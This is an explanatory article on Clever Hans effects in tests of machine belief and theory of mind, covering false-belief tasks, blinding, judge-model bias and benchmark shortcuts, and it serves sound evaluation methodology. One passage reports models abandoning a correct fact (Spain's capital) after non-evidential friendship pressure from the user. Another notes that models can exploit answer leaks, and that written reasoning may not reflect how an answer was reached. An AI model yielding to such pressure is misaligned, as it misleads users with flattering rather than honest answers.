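# Clever Hans effects and unintended cueing in experiments on machine belief

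## What experiments on machine belief try to show, and how a cue can imitate it

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his right forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, trained him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. By 1904, von Osten was showing him every day, free of charge, in a Berlin courtyard. When someone asked Hans for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten times, for 9/10. He answered strangers correctly even when von Osten was away, so a deliberate trick seemed unlikely. Hans could not count, but he had learned to watch the questioner and stop tapping when that person made a tiny involuntary movement at the right number. The psychologist Pfungst worked this out, and concluded in *Clever Hans* (1911) that any higher thinking in the performance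 was the questioner's.

Researchers call it a Clever Hans effect when a subject succeeds by following an unintended cue, which is any feature of the test situation that points to the expected answer without the subject needing the ability under test. Large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from a huge body of text to predict how a text continues, can also succeed this way. When a model answers as a believer would, or as someone who understands other people's beliefs would, the experimenter still has to find out what produced the answer.

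### Two questions about belief

Experiments on machine belief address two questions. The first is whether a model can attribute beliefs to others, for example by working out that a character in a story believes something false. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. The second is whether the model has beliefs of its own, such as a belief about what the capital of Spain is. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because a program might track perfectly who believes what in a novel without holding any views itself, or have settled views on geography and still be very bad at telling what a character knows.

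To test whether a model can attribute beliefs, researchers usually give it a story, ask what a character thinks, and score the reply. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that people disagree about such scores partly because some want to know whether the model's answers match people's answers, while others want to know whether the model reaches them by the same kind of computation. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which a child or an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks into a mirror and passes by touching its own forehead. An engineer could build a robot with a single rule, to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself.

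Researchers can look beyond a model's answers to its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the prompt and replying. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent beliefs as distinct from reality, and that these representations can causally influence their answers about what characters think. According to the survey, there is limited evidence that models resemble people at this level.

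It is hard to tell from a single answer whether a model has beliefs of its own. If a doctor says that a patient probably has kidney disease but sees no reason to test for it, we start to doubt that she meant it. So researchers look for consistency across situations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model sixteen prompts about each of 500 patients who might have chronic kidney disease, 500 positions from Werewolf (a party game about finding a hidden enemy), and 500 forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. A bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not is worth taking at any probability above one third, so a model that reports 40% should take it (the expected gain is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = +0.2 points).

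Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers about a case to infer one number, a degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. The two researchers grant that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. This consistency is evidence against a cue in the wording of one prompt, which would shift one answer and leave the other fifteen unchanged. It is weaker evidence against a cue in the description of the patient, which all sixteen prompts share.

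Researchers also use activations to study a model's own beliefs. They train linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a property such as the truth of a statement from the activations.

### The false-belief task

The usual test of whether someone attributes beliefs to others is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced for children in 1983. A character misses a change in the world, and a question follows that has a correct answer only from the character's outdated belief. In the best-known version the characters are Sally and Anne:

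> Sally puts her sandwich on the table and leaves the room. Anne then moves the sandwich under the couch. Sally comes back. Where will Sally look for her sandwich?

The correct answer is the table. Anyone who has followed the story knows that the sandwich is under the couch, but Sally does not. Experimenters usually also ask where the sandwich really is, to check that the subject followed the story.

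A correct answer here is weak evidence taken alone, since a subject might simply suppose that characters in such stories are always wrong. The remedy is a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character does know of the change, so that the answer reverses:

> Sally puts her sandwich on the table and stays in the room. Sally watches Anne move the sandwich under the couch. Sally leaves the room and comes back. Where will Sally look for her sandwich?

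Now Sally will look under the couch. The people, the object and the two places are the same as before, but what she saw has changed.

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, built this precaution into the scoring. In one story, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label and does not look inside, so she should expect chocolate. In the three control stories, Sam looks inside first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag holds. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, which made eight, and after each one tested both what the bag contained and what Sam believed. A model had to get all sixteen prompts right to solve the task.

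Suppose a model always gets the contents right but completes every prompt about Sam's belief by repeating the label. It is right on all eight prompts about contents. On the eight about belief, it is right for the false-belief story and the story with the correct label, in both versions, and wrong on the other four. It therefore scores 12 out of 16, or 75%, without taking any account of what Sam knows. Under Kosinski's rule it has solved no tasks, so an experimenter who reported the share of solved tasks instead of the share of correct prompts would give the same model a score of zero.

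### From prompt to probability

A language model receives its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme, described in Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number. The model uses the whole sequence to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token and adds it to the end, and the model computes again. In a conversation, the sequence also contains the earlier turns. In a purely written test, a cue can therefore be only in the text of the prompt or in what the model retained from training.

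This arrangement lets the experimenter measure how strongly a model favors one answer, as well as whether it is right. The prompt can stop just before the word that reveals the answer, so that the experimenter can compare the probabilities of the two candidates. In Kosinski's story, Sam phones a friend about her find, and the text breaks off after "a bag full of". If a company does not reveal the probabilities, the experimenter can estimate them by running the prompt many times, and Kosinski ran each one 1,000 times. In the control where Sam looks into the bag first, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) continued with "popcorn" 88.5% of the time and with "chocolate" 11.5%.

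A convenient way to express such a preference is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

log-odds = ln(0.885 / 0.115) = ln(7.70) ≈ 2.04

A log-odds of zero means that the two answers are equally probable, and a negative value means that "chocolate" is more probable. Log-odds are useful for measuring the effect of a cue because percentages understate changes near the ends of the scale. A cue that raises "popcorn" from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds. One that raises it from 88.5% to 98.5% also adds ten percentage points, but it removes most of the remaining wrong answers and adds 2.14 to the log-odds.

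In several of Kosinski's conditions, the wrong word appeared in none of the 1,000 runs, so calculating the log-odds means dividing by zero, which gives an infinite value. His margin of error at that extreme is 0.6 percentage points, so we can safely say only that the log-odds are at least about ln(99.4 / 0.6), or 5.1.

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of the answer depends on that reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason repeatedly about the same case, and differences between the reasoning texts accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities the models reported. For such models it makes sense to repeat the whole run, including the reasoning, rather than only the final answer.

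### The narrow and the wide sense

In animal research, the term "Clever Hans effect" has a narrow sense, in which the cue is a live signal from a person who knows the answer. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, a study of pointing, explains that experimenters usually know the correct solution and that an animal may respond to their unintentional cues instead of solving the problem. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, concludes that whoever knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response.

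In machine learning, the term has widened to cover any unintended feature that predicts the answer, whether it comes from a person or is in the data itself. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, count image recognition among the field's Clever Hans cases. Networks can name objects in photographs as well as people do, yet fail on images with changes too small for a person to see, because they rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

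The two senses call for different remedies. A text interface removes gesture and posture, which were nearly all that Hans had to go on, but a written test can still contain cues for a language model. Kosinski points out that merely mentioning Sam and the label in one sentence might lead a model to quote the label whenever a question concerns her beliefs. The order of the answers can also be a cue if the test writer tends to put the correct one first. Keller and Eisenmann report the complaint that GPT-4's training data probably included published theory-of-mind tests, in which case the opening words of a familiar story could be enough to produce the published answer. Having a computer administer the test with no human present does not remove these flaws, and the score will be just as misleading.

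The Clever Hans effect in the narrow sense can also occur in text, through the questioner's next message. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested models that at first rejected the claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. The researchers got them to agree that user and model were friends and that friends must trust each other, and some of the models then accepted the claim. None of those messages contained any evidence about Spain. The pressure was deliberate here, but an experimenter can apply it by accident, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers.

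### Opposed predictions

Repeating a test does not help distinguish a belief from a cue if both lead to the same answer. More correct sums from Hans, for example, would not have shown whether he was calculating or following a cue. One could default to the explanation that uses the simpler mental faculty, following Morgan's Canon, an old maxim of animal psychology. But Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, note that the maxim may lack justification, and they ask for tests that rule out rival explanations such as associative learning, as research on animals and children has tried to do.

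Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who led the investigation of Hans, gave a good example of such a test in a supplement to Pfungst's book, where he regrets that von Osten never asked the horse for the cube root of 729. Von Osten explained every new concept before he used it, and he had not taught Hans roots. A horse that calculated from what it had learned should have failed, but one that watched the questioner should have tapped nine times, so a correct answer would have been evidence against calculation.

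Every control for cues depends on finding a situation of this kind, where the belief explanation and the cue explanation predict different answers. The experimenter has to write down what each would predict before running the test. Take the Sally stories again, and add a third in which Sally goes out to buy a blanket for the couch:

> Sally puts her sandwich on the table and goes out to buy a blanket for the couch. Anne then moves the sandwich under the couch. Sally comes back. Where will Sally look for her sandwich?

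| How the model might answer | Sally leaves | Sally watches | Sally buys a blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows what Sally knows | table | couch | table |
| Assumes the character is wrong | table | table | table |
| Names the real location | couch | couch | couch |
| Names the last place mentioned in a sentence with "Sally" | table | couch | couch |

The true-belief control can detect a model that always assumes the character is mistaken, but not one that matches names to places, which gets both standard stories right and fails only when the blanket is added. A control rules out only cues that would lead to a wrong answer on it, and the experimenter has to have thought of those cues.

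The same reasoning can show that a model's low score is undeserved. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used stories about social blunders. In one, Lisa calls her friend Jill's curtains horrible without knowing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 did worse than people on questions such as whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and Meta's LLaMA2-70B did better. Yet OpenAI's models said that the speaker knew in only 2 of 349 responses. Nearly all their errors were replies that the story did not give enough information.

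Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for the models' failures: the models could not infer what the speaker knew, could not rank the possibilities, or identified the likeliest one but did not commit to it. To tell these apart, they asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know. A model that could not make the inference should still answer wrongly, one that could not rank should rate the two as equally likely, and one that was only overcautious should now answer correctly. GPT-4 got every item right, but LLaMA2's lead proved illusory when the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know. The correct answer in the original stories had always been "no", so a model biased towards calling people ignorant could get a perfect score.

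## Keep the answer from those who ask and those who score

Pfungst found that Hans failed when his questioner did not know the answer. Blinding applies that finding by keeping the expected answer, or the condition an item belongs to, from everyone who could pass it on to the subject or read it into the response. Somebody has to know the answer to set up the test, so the experimenter lists everyone who has contact with the subject or its responses and decides what each of them must not know.

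| Role | Must not know | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Item writer | the hypothesis; how any model has answered so far | Stories in the favoured condition come out clearer |
| Questioner | the correct answer | Tone, posture or a follow-up question gives it away |
| Handler or helper | the correct answer; what the subject saw | The helper steers the subject, or answers for it |
| Scorer | the condition; who gave the response | Unclear responses count as the expected ones |
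| Automated judge | the condition; which model gave the response; the result the experimenter hopes for | The same, across thousands of responses |

People who test sniffer dogs distinguish single-blind from double-blind tests. In a single-blind test, the evaluator knows where the target scent is but the handler does not. *Double-Blind Assessment*, a glossary entry from NIST, the American standards institute, defines a double-blind test as one in which neither of them knows where the scent is or whether there is one at all. Hiding whether there is a scent matters because a handler who knows that there is exactly one target can keep the dog searching until it reacts to something.

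Single-blind testing is still the usual procedure. According to *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*, this is because an evaluator who knows the answer can confirm a find at once, so the handler can reward the dog in time. But the evaluator's behaviour can reveal the location to both the dog and the handler. In *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* (2026), for instance, the evaluator knew which two of ten boxes held explosives.

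The people who prepare a test can also leave traces. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) describes an Oregon court case about a drug dog's certification. The people who hid the drugs wore gloves and walked to many parts of the area, so that a dog could not succeed by following human scent to the most recently disturbed spot. The handlers did not know where the drugs were hidden.

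### How an expectation reaches the result

In 1963 the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave twelve students five rats each to train in a maze. They told half the students that their rats came from a maze-bright strain and the other half that theirs came from a maze-dull one, but they had assigned ordinary rats at random. The "bright" rats averaged 2.32 correct runs a day and the "dull" rats 1.54. Scientific American (1968) adds that the "dull" rats sometimes would not leave the starting position, and that the students with "bright" rats said they had handled them more, and more gently.

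Psychologists call this an experimenter expectancy effect. It need not be a Clever Hans effect, because gentle handling does not show a rat which arm of a maze is correct, and the "bright" rats may really have learned more. But a researcher comparing two real strains would be misled whether the rats were cued or had learned more. Although the experiment used sixty rats, its sample size for testing the effect of expectation was only twelve, because the expectation varied only between the twelve students.

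A sniffer dog's handler may expect to find a scent in a particular place. In *Handler Beliefs Affect Scent Detection Dog Outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) had 18 certified teams of dog and handler search four rooms of a church twice each, for a total of 144 searches. The researchers had hidden no drugs or explosives in any room. According to UC Davis Health (2011), they told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper would mark the scent's location in two of the rooms. They also hid sausages and tennis balls in two rooms, one with paper and one without, to attract the dogs themselves.

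The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false. Only 15% of the searches, about 22, had no alerts, and eight of those were by a single team that never alerted. In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere, and more at the paper than at the sausages and balls. The average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, but this is poor evidence that the handlers' beliefs had no effect, since they had reason to expect a scent in the unmarked rooms too.

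The handlers could have produced this pattern by steering their dogs towards the paper or by calling an alert when a dog merely sniffed there. Papet, who trains and tests such teams, has found that handlers can cue a dog by slowing down, staring at a hiding place or tightening the leash. The observers in the church did not know which condition they were watching, but they wrote down what the handler called, so their blinding did not protect against a handler who misread the dog. Nobody filmed the searches, so Lit herself wanted a replication on video.

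Ensminger and Papet also object that the experimenters had briefly carried bags of marijuana and gunpowder into the rooms, to keep up the deception, and may have left some smell behind. This could explain some of the false alerts, but it hardly explains why they clustered around pieces of paper.

Tests of facilitated communication established much more clearly who was answering. A helper supports the hand or arm of a person who speaks little or not at all, often someone with autism, while that person types. Many of the messages were fluent, and the helpers believed that their clients had written them. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested twelve clients with nine helpers, showing them pictures of everyday objects so that neither could see the other's picture. Sometimes the two pictures were the same, sometimes they differed, and sometimes the helper saw none.

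Suppose the client sees a picture of a key and the helper sees a picture of a cup. The typed word should be "key" if the client is the author and "cup" if the helper is. The clients typed a correct answer only when the helper had seen the same picture, and when the pictures differed, some answers named the helper's. The message-passing version uses the same logic. The client sees or does something while the helper is out of the room, then has to report it by typing.

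Showing the helper and the client different pictures is more informative than keeping the helper ignorant. If an uninformed helper gets no correct answers, the client may have been having a bad day or disliked being tested. Neither would explain why the typed answer is "cup" when only the helper saw a cup.

### Cueing is a hypothesis to test

None of this means that an informed person always gives the answer away. In *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, Schmidjell and colleagues tested 69 pet dogs, each with its owner sitting directly behind it. In most of the groups an experimenter pointed at one of two flower pots for two seconds, and then the owner let the dog go. Both pots always contained food, but the owners did not know this, so the researchers could give them different beliefs about where the dog ought to go:

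| What the owner believed | Did the experimenter point? | What the dogs did |
|---|---|---|
| Food is where the experimenter points | yes | followed the pointing |
| Food is in the other pot | yes | followed the pointing |
| Nothing (blindfold and earphones) | yes | followed the pointing |
| Food is in the pot the experimenter named | no | chose at random |

The owners' beliefs made no measurable difference. Hegedüs, Bálint and colleagues (2013) reached the same conclusion with another pointing task in *Owners fail to influence the choices of dogs*.

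In their first experiment, Schmidjell and colleagues asked owners not to influence their dogs. The owners had no visible effect, though with 17 or 18 dogs in a group, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. In a second experiment, owners were asked to send the dog to a particular pot using any signal they liked, as long as they stayed in the chair. Ten of 16 dogs went where the owner wanted more often than chance would explain, but only two of 15 did when the experimenter had just pointed at the other pot. So owners could direct their dogs, but a clear signal from someone else weakened even open instructions.

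The evidence from experiments on people is also mixed. Rosenthal and Fode had experimenters ask people to rate how successful the faces in photographs looked, and the experimenters who expected high ratings obtained higher ones. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, had three groups carry out the photograph task with different information about what result to expect, and found no sign of the effect.

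Two studies of sniffer dogs differ on how much double-blind testing changes results. Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing*, analysed six years of narcotics tests with 133 teams. When the evaluator knew the answer, teams succeeded in 94% of attempts with vehicles and 100% of attempts with luggage. When neither evaluator nor handler knew, they succeeded in 72% and 88%.

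The lack of evaluator cues is an obvious explanation for the failures in double-blind trials, but unfamiliarity with the format probably contributed, because many teams that failed passed on their second attempt. The double-blind trials also concealed the number of targets, which made it harder to know when to stop searching.

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, found no such drop. Their 14 professional and 39 amateur teams were about equally accurate whether the judge watched the search or faced a wall. However, the judge was a researcher who knew about unintentional cueing, and she knew where the scent was in both conditions. Facing the wall hid her face and gaze, but neither test was double-blind by NIST's definition. The result is good evidence that a careful judge can watch without spoiling a test, but little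 evidence that an ordinary judge can.

The same researchers had 59 teams search three areas, the last of them empty, and told about half of the handlers that there were exactly two targets. Among amateurs, the uninformed teams searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer, and their dogs looked back at the handler about three times as often. False alerts were no more common. The informed handlers may not have absorbed the information, though, because they reported expecting a scent in the empty area as much as the others did. Eight amateurs had found both targets and so should have known that nothing was left, but two of them still called a false alert.

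Blinding everybody protects a study against cueing but doesn't show whether any would have occurred. A more informative design runs half the trials with a questioner or handler who knows the answer and half with one who doesn't, then compares the results. If the two halves agree, earlier results obtained without blinding become more believable.

### Keeping a familiar person in the test

The simplest way to stop a familiar person from cueing is to replace them with a stranger, but this can make a capable subject fail. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine detection dogs found fewer targets with a second handler than with their first, and spent more of their time distracted. Three would not work for the second handler at all. An experimenter who saw only those three with the second handler might have concluded that the first had been cueing them.

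Blindfolding a familiar person also has a drawback. In the study by Schmidjell and colleagues, dogs with blindfolded owners followed the pointing less often in the second ten trials than in the first, while the other groups showed no clear decline. The researchers suspect that these dogs lost motivation because owners who cannot see or hear what is happening give less encouragement, but they call this explanation speculative.

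It is often better to keep the familiar person in the experiment and block the path a cue could take. Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Julia Fischer did this in 2004 with Rico, a border collie whose owners reported that he knew the names of about 200 objects. The experimenter laid out ten of the objects in one room, then joined the owner and Rico in another. The owner asked for an object by name, and Rico went to fetch it from the first room, where he could see neither of them. He brought the right object 37 times out of 40, compared with about four expected by chance.

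The owner knew the answer on every trial because he had to say the word, but Rico could not see him glance or change posture while choosing. The procedure would not work for Hans, who answered by tapping, because somebody had to be present to count the taps. It suits tasks in which the subject can make the whole choice alone and bring back a result.

### Writing items and choosing prompts for a language model

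When an automatic script sends a language model a fixed set of questions, no one can react while the model is answering, so the script works roughly as the second room did for Rico. But the people who wrote the questions knew the answers, and their expectations can shape the questions before the script runs.

A researcher who expects models to fail at false beliefs may unintentionally write complicated false-belief stories and simple true-belief controls. Someone who does not know the hypothesis should therefore write the items, as in Kosinski's study. The writer needs to know who leaves, what moves, and which question follows, but not which condition is expected to be harder. If a language model writes the items, its instructions should also omit the hypothesis and the expected difference in difficulty. The writer should not see how the tested model does on early drafts, because that makes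 it tempting to revise only the stories the model fails.

Researchers should also set the rules for discarding items in advance. Schmidjell and colleagues describe an earlier pointing study that excluded 18.97% of its trials because a coder saw an owner or experimenter make a mistake. Nobody had tested whether these mistakes influenced the dogs. When so many trials can be excluded, whoever decides on exclusions should not know what the subject chose. For a language model, this means deciding whether a story is too ambiguous to keep before reading any answers to it.

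The wording of the prompt around the story gives researchers even more room to influence the result. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, and one model's accuracy varied by as much as 76 percentage points. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the one that scores best has used the expected answers to choose the prompt, and blinding everyone else does not correct for that.

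The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose a model guesses between two answers on 20 stories, and the researcher will count 15 or more correct as a success. With a single prompt, the probability of a success by luck is 21,700 / 1,048,576, or about 2.1%. If the researcher tries *k* prompts and the guesses are independent, the probability that at least one prompt succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0207)^*k*

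| Prompts tried | Probability that a guessing model passes with at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 18.9% |
| 20 | 34.2% |
| 50 | 64.9% |

If a model is only guessing, the best of ten independent prompts will average 13.4 correct out of 20, or 67%. Real prompts are rarely independent. A model that always names the last location will do so under most wordings, which makes the inflation smaller. But researchers seldom count the wordings they tried informally before the experiment, and these can make it larger.

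A sceptic can make the same mistake in the other direction by reporting the worst prompt. A model whose true accuracy on such stories is 80% has a 28% chance of scoring 12 or lower on at least one of ten independent prompts. A guessing model scores 12 or higher on a single prompt a quarter of the time, so the worst prompt could make a fairly competent model look like a guesser.

The cleanest solution is to choose one prompt, or a small set, before seeing any results and to report the score for each. If the researcher has to test several prompts first because some models misunderstand the required format, they can use one set of stories to choose the prompt and a different set for the test. The guessing model then averages 10 out of 20 again. The researcher can also raise the pass mark. With ten prompts, requiring 17 correct answers instead of 15 keeps the probability of passing by luck just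 below 1.3%.

Testing the winning prompt on new stories protects only against the possibility that it won by luck. If the prompt contains a cue, such as a reminder to think about what each character has seen, its advantage will carry over to every new story, and the researcher will have a repeatable result without knowing its cause.

### Scoring without knowing the condition

Scorers are the people behavioural researchers most often forget to blind, or at least forget to report blinding. Gordon Burghardt and colleagues (2012) surveyed leading journals of animal behaviour and found that fewer than 10% of the articles reported blind scoring. Some of the other studies may have used it without saying so, but readers can't tell.

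Knowing the condition affects a scorer's judgment most when replies are unclear. Suppose a model gives 100 replies in each of two conditions, and in both conditions 70 are plainly right, 20 are plainly wrong and 10 could go either way ("She'll go to the table, unless she guesses that it's under the couch"). A scorer who expects success in the first condition and failure in the second, and settles the unclear replies accordingly, will report 80% correct in the first and 70% in the second, even though the replies were equally good.

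In a false-belief task, it helps to separate reading a reply from marking it. The scorer sees only the reply and records whether it names the table, the couch, both or neither. A program then compares this record with the answer key, so the scorer never needs to know which place is correct. The experimenter decides beforehand how to mark "both".

Many researchers now leave the scoring to a language model, usually called a judge model, because it can read thousands of replies cheaply. A judge model has no stake in the hypothesis, but information in its prompt can affect its scores. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale (2025) had four language models assess 4,800 short texts on disputed topics, with and without a stated author. When no author was given, the models largely agreed with each other. When the prompt attributed the same texts to a Chinese person, all four gave lower ratings, including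 the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The equivalent in an experiment on machine belief would be a judge that reads "reply by GPT-4" or "false-belief condition" above the text it scores. Deleting such labels may not be enough, because a model's style can identify it. Dawei Li and colleagues (2025) found that judge models favour replies from models trained on the judge's own output. It is therefore safer to choose a judge unrelated to the models under test, or to use several judges from different companies and check whether they rank the models alike.

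Withholding the answer key from a judge is harder when the task is difficult, because judge models grade badly on questions they cannot answer themselves, as Michael Krumdick and colleagues (2025) found. In their study, a small judge given reference answers written by people agreed with human graders better than a stronger judge given references from a model. A judge evidently relies on the key it receives, so a correct key helps, but an error in the key can affect the grading of every reply. Stories about sandwiches rarely need a key at this stage, since the judge can simply record the place named in the reply. If a judge does need a key, a person should verify it first, and the prompt should still leave out the experimental condition and the hoped-for result.

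Blinding can also fail because the reply reveals the condition. If a model's explanation includes "Sally watched Anne move it", the scorer can tell which story the model was given. To check for this, the experimenter can ask scorers to guess the condition of, for example, 100 replies, 50 from each of two conditions. A scorer who guesses at random will get about 50 right and has less than a 3% chance of getting 60 or more. If the scorers get 60 or more right, the experimenter can show them only the sentence that names the place, or have the model answer with a single word.

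## Check whether the prompt gives the answer away

The text of a test can leak the answer through a cue such as a telling word or the position of the right option. Blinding the people who write, ask and score the test doesn't remove these leaks. The experimenter can look for them by deleting the information that the answer should depend on and seeing whether the model still answers correctly. Some cues can't be deleted. For example, every story has to mention one of its places last. The experimenter then has to make the cue point to the wrong answer as often as to the right one.

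### Delete what the answer depends on

A partial-input baseline is the score a system reaches when the information needed to answer is missing from the item. In the Sally stories, that information is whether Sally saw Anne move the sandwich. Without it, the false-belief story and its true-belief control should be identical. In both, Sally puts her sandwich on the table, Anne moves it under the couch, and Sally wants it. The correct answer is still "table" for one story and "couch" for the other. A model that receives the same text twice has no basis for giving different answers, so on average it gets half the items right.

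Suppose the writer ended every false-belief story with "Sally comes back for her sandwich" and every true-belief story with "Sally wants her sandwich". The words "comes back" remain after the deletion, and a model could use them to score 100%. Much smaller leaks are detectable too. On 200 stories, a guessing model gets 115 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a baseline of 57.5% is a reason to search the text for cues.

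What to delete depends on where the leak might be:

| What the model still receives | Score without a leak | Leaks this can find |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options only | 1 / number of options | Wrong options that are shorter, odder or differently worded |
| Question and options, no story | 1 / number of options | Words that the question shares with the right option |
| Story and question, without the sentence that fixes what the character knows | 50% on matched pairs | Other differences between the two versions |

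The experimenter can give the incomplete items to the model under test or train a separate model on them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, did both with Qwen3-4B, a small language model that saw only the answer options. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark (a published set of test items) with ten options per question, it scored 23% without training and 41% after training on other items, compared with 10% for guessing. Training exposes more leaks because the model learns which cues mark the right options in that benchmark. A model without this training may never use those cues, so the untrained baseline is the better check on a particular model, even though the trained one is the better check on the test.

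The same researchers examined TruthfulQA, which many people use to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. In its first version, a reader could often find the right answer among four options by picking the odd one out, without reading the question. The second version has only two options, one true and one false, but the trained model still chose the true one 83% of the time without seeing the question.

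### How to read the baseline

A high baseline means that the remaining text carries information about the answer. It doesn't show that a model uses this information when it has the whole item, and a model that does use it may still be reasoning in the way the experimenter wanted to test. For example, it might work out from "comes back" that Sally had been away and so missed the move. Another model might only have learned that "comes back" goes with the first place mentioned in the story.

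Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, looked for this difference in models' written reasoning. They gave 12 models the options of science and general-knowledge questions without the questions. All 12 beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on a school science test. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models used knowledge that the question was meant to test, and sometimes they guessed the missing question and answered that. On the science test, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of cases where the model chose correctly and 9% where it did not. A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, and some of the questions may have been in the models' training data.

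*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, uses this distinction. It flags a question only if models can choose the right option without seeing the question and also guess the missing question incorrectly. This rule suits an existing benchmark with thousands of questions, but someone writing new belief stories should remove the leak, since changing an ending takes a minute.

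Changing one option can sometimes show that the prompt gives the answer away. Balepur and colleagues describe a question about the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Shown only the options, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine as the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle.

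A low baseline does not rule out a cue in the full item. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that a trivial pattern may appear only when the item is complete. Suppose a model names the second place whenever a story contains the word "watches" and the first place otherwise. It gets both standard Sally stories right. If the experimenter deletes the sentence in which Sally watches Anne, the cue is gone too, and the baseline falls to 50%, as it would for a model that had been reasoning about Sally. The experimenter can expose this model only with stories in which the presence of "watches" doesn't match whether Sally knows about the move, such as one in which she watches television while Anne moves the sandwich.

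### What searches of belief tests have found

In 2019, Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel showed that earlier question-answering datasets about belief contained regularities that a program could exploit, and they built a replacement called ToMi. *DeSIQ* (2023) reported that T5-small, a small language model, could answer every question in the development set of Social-IQ, a social-intelligence benchmark, by exploiting biases in the benchmark.

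Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, searched eight theory-of-mind benchmarks, including ToMi. They showed a language model a small sample of items with the answers and asked it to suggest simple rules that would produce those answers. They then wrote each rule as a short program and scored it on items that the language model had not seen. A rule counted as a leak if it beat guessing, or always giving the commonest answer, by at least 20 percentage points and luck was an unlikely explanation. They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an option, predicted which option was correct. Four of the eight benchmarks failed:

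| Benchmark | Simple rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the first character named in the question leaves | 95% |
| ExploreToM | Name the only or most prominent room; if the question is about a container, name the last one mentioned | 87% |
| ToMi | For "really" or "now", name the last container; for "beginning", name the first | 75% |
| FANToM | Say that a person knows if the excerpt contains their name; reject any option with "does not provide" | 86% of the items the rules cover |

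The figure for ExploreToM comes from two rules that cover the whole benchmark between them. The room rule applies to 58% of the items and is right on 98% of those, and the container rule applies to the other 42% and is right on 72%:

0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.72 = 0.87

Some of these percentages are more damaging than others. The ToMi rules work on control questions about reality and memory. If a question asks where the apple *really* is, naming the last container is the right way to answer it. As with Kosinski's popcorn stories, a model can get a high average without reasoning about belief, so the belief questions need a separate score. The Hi-ToM result is worse because the rule works on questions about what one character thinks another thinks, and it reaches 99% on the most deeply nested ones.

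OpenAI's GPT-4o scored more than ten points below the simple rules, so it can't have been following them consistently. The same may not hold for models trained on such a benchmark. Zhong and colleagues trained a small model on ExploreToM, and its score on that benchmark rose from 49.5% to over 93%. Its score on Hi-ToM, which it had not trained on, fell from 38.5% to below 33%.

*ToMATO*, one of the four benchmarks that passed, consists of conversations between two role-playing language models. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) had each model write down its private thoughts before speaking, and used these thoughts as the correct answers. People who invent wrong options tend to make them shorter than the right one, so the researchers took the wrong options from the same character's thoughts at other moments. A program that picks the option sharing the most words with the question scored 36.8%,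 compared with 25% for guessing.

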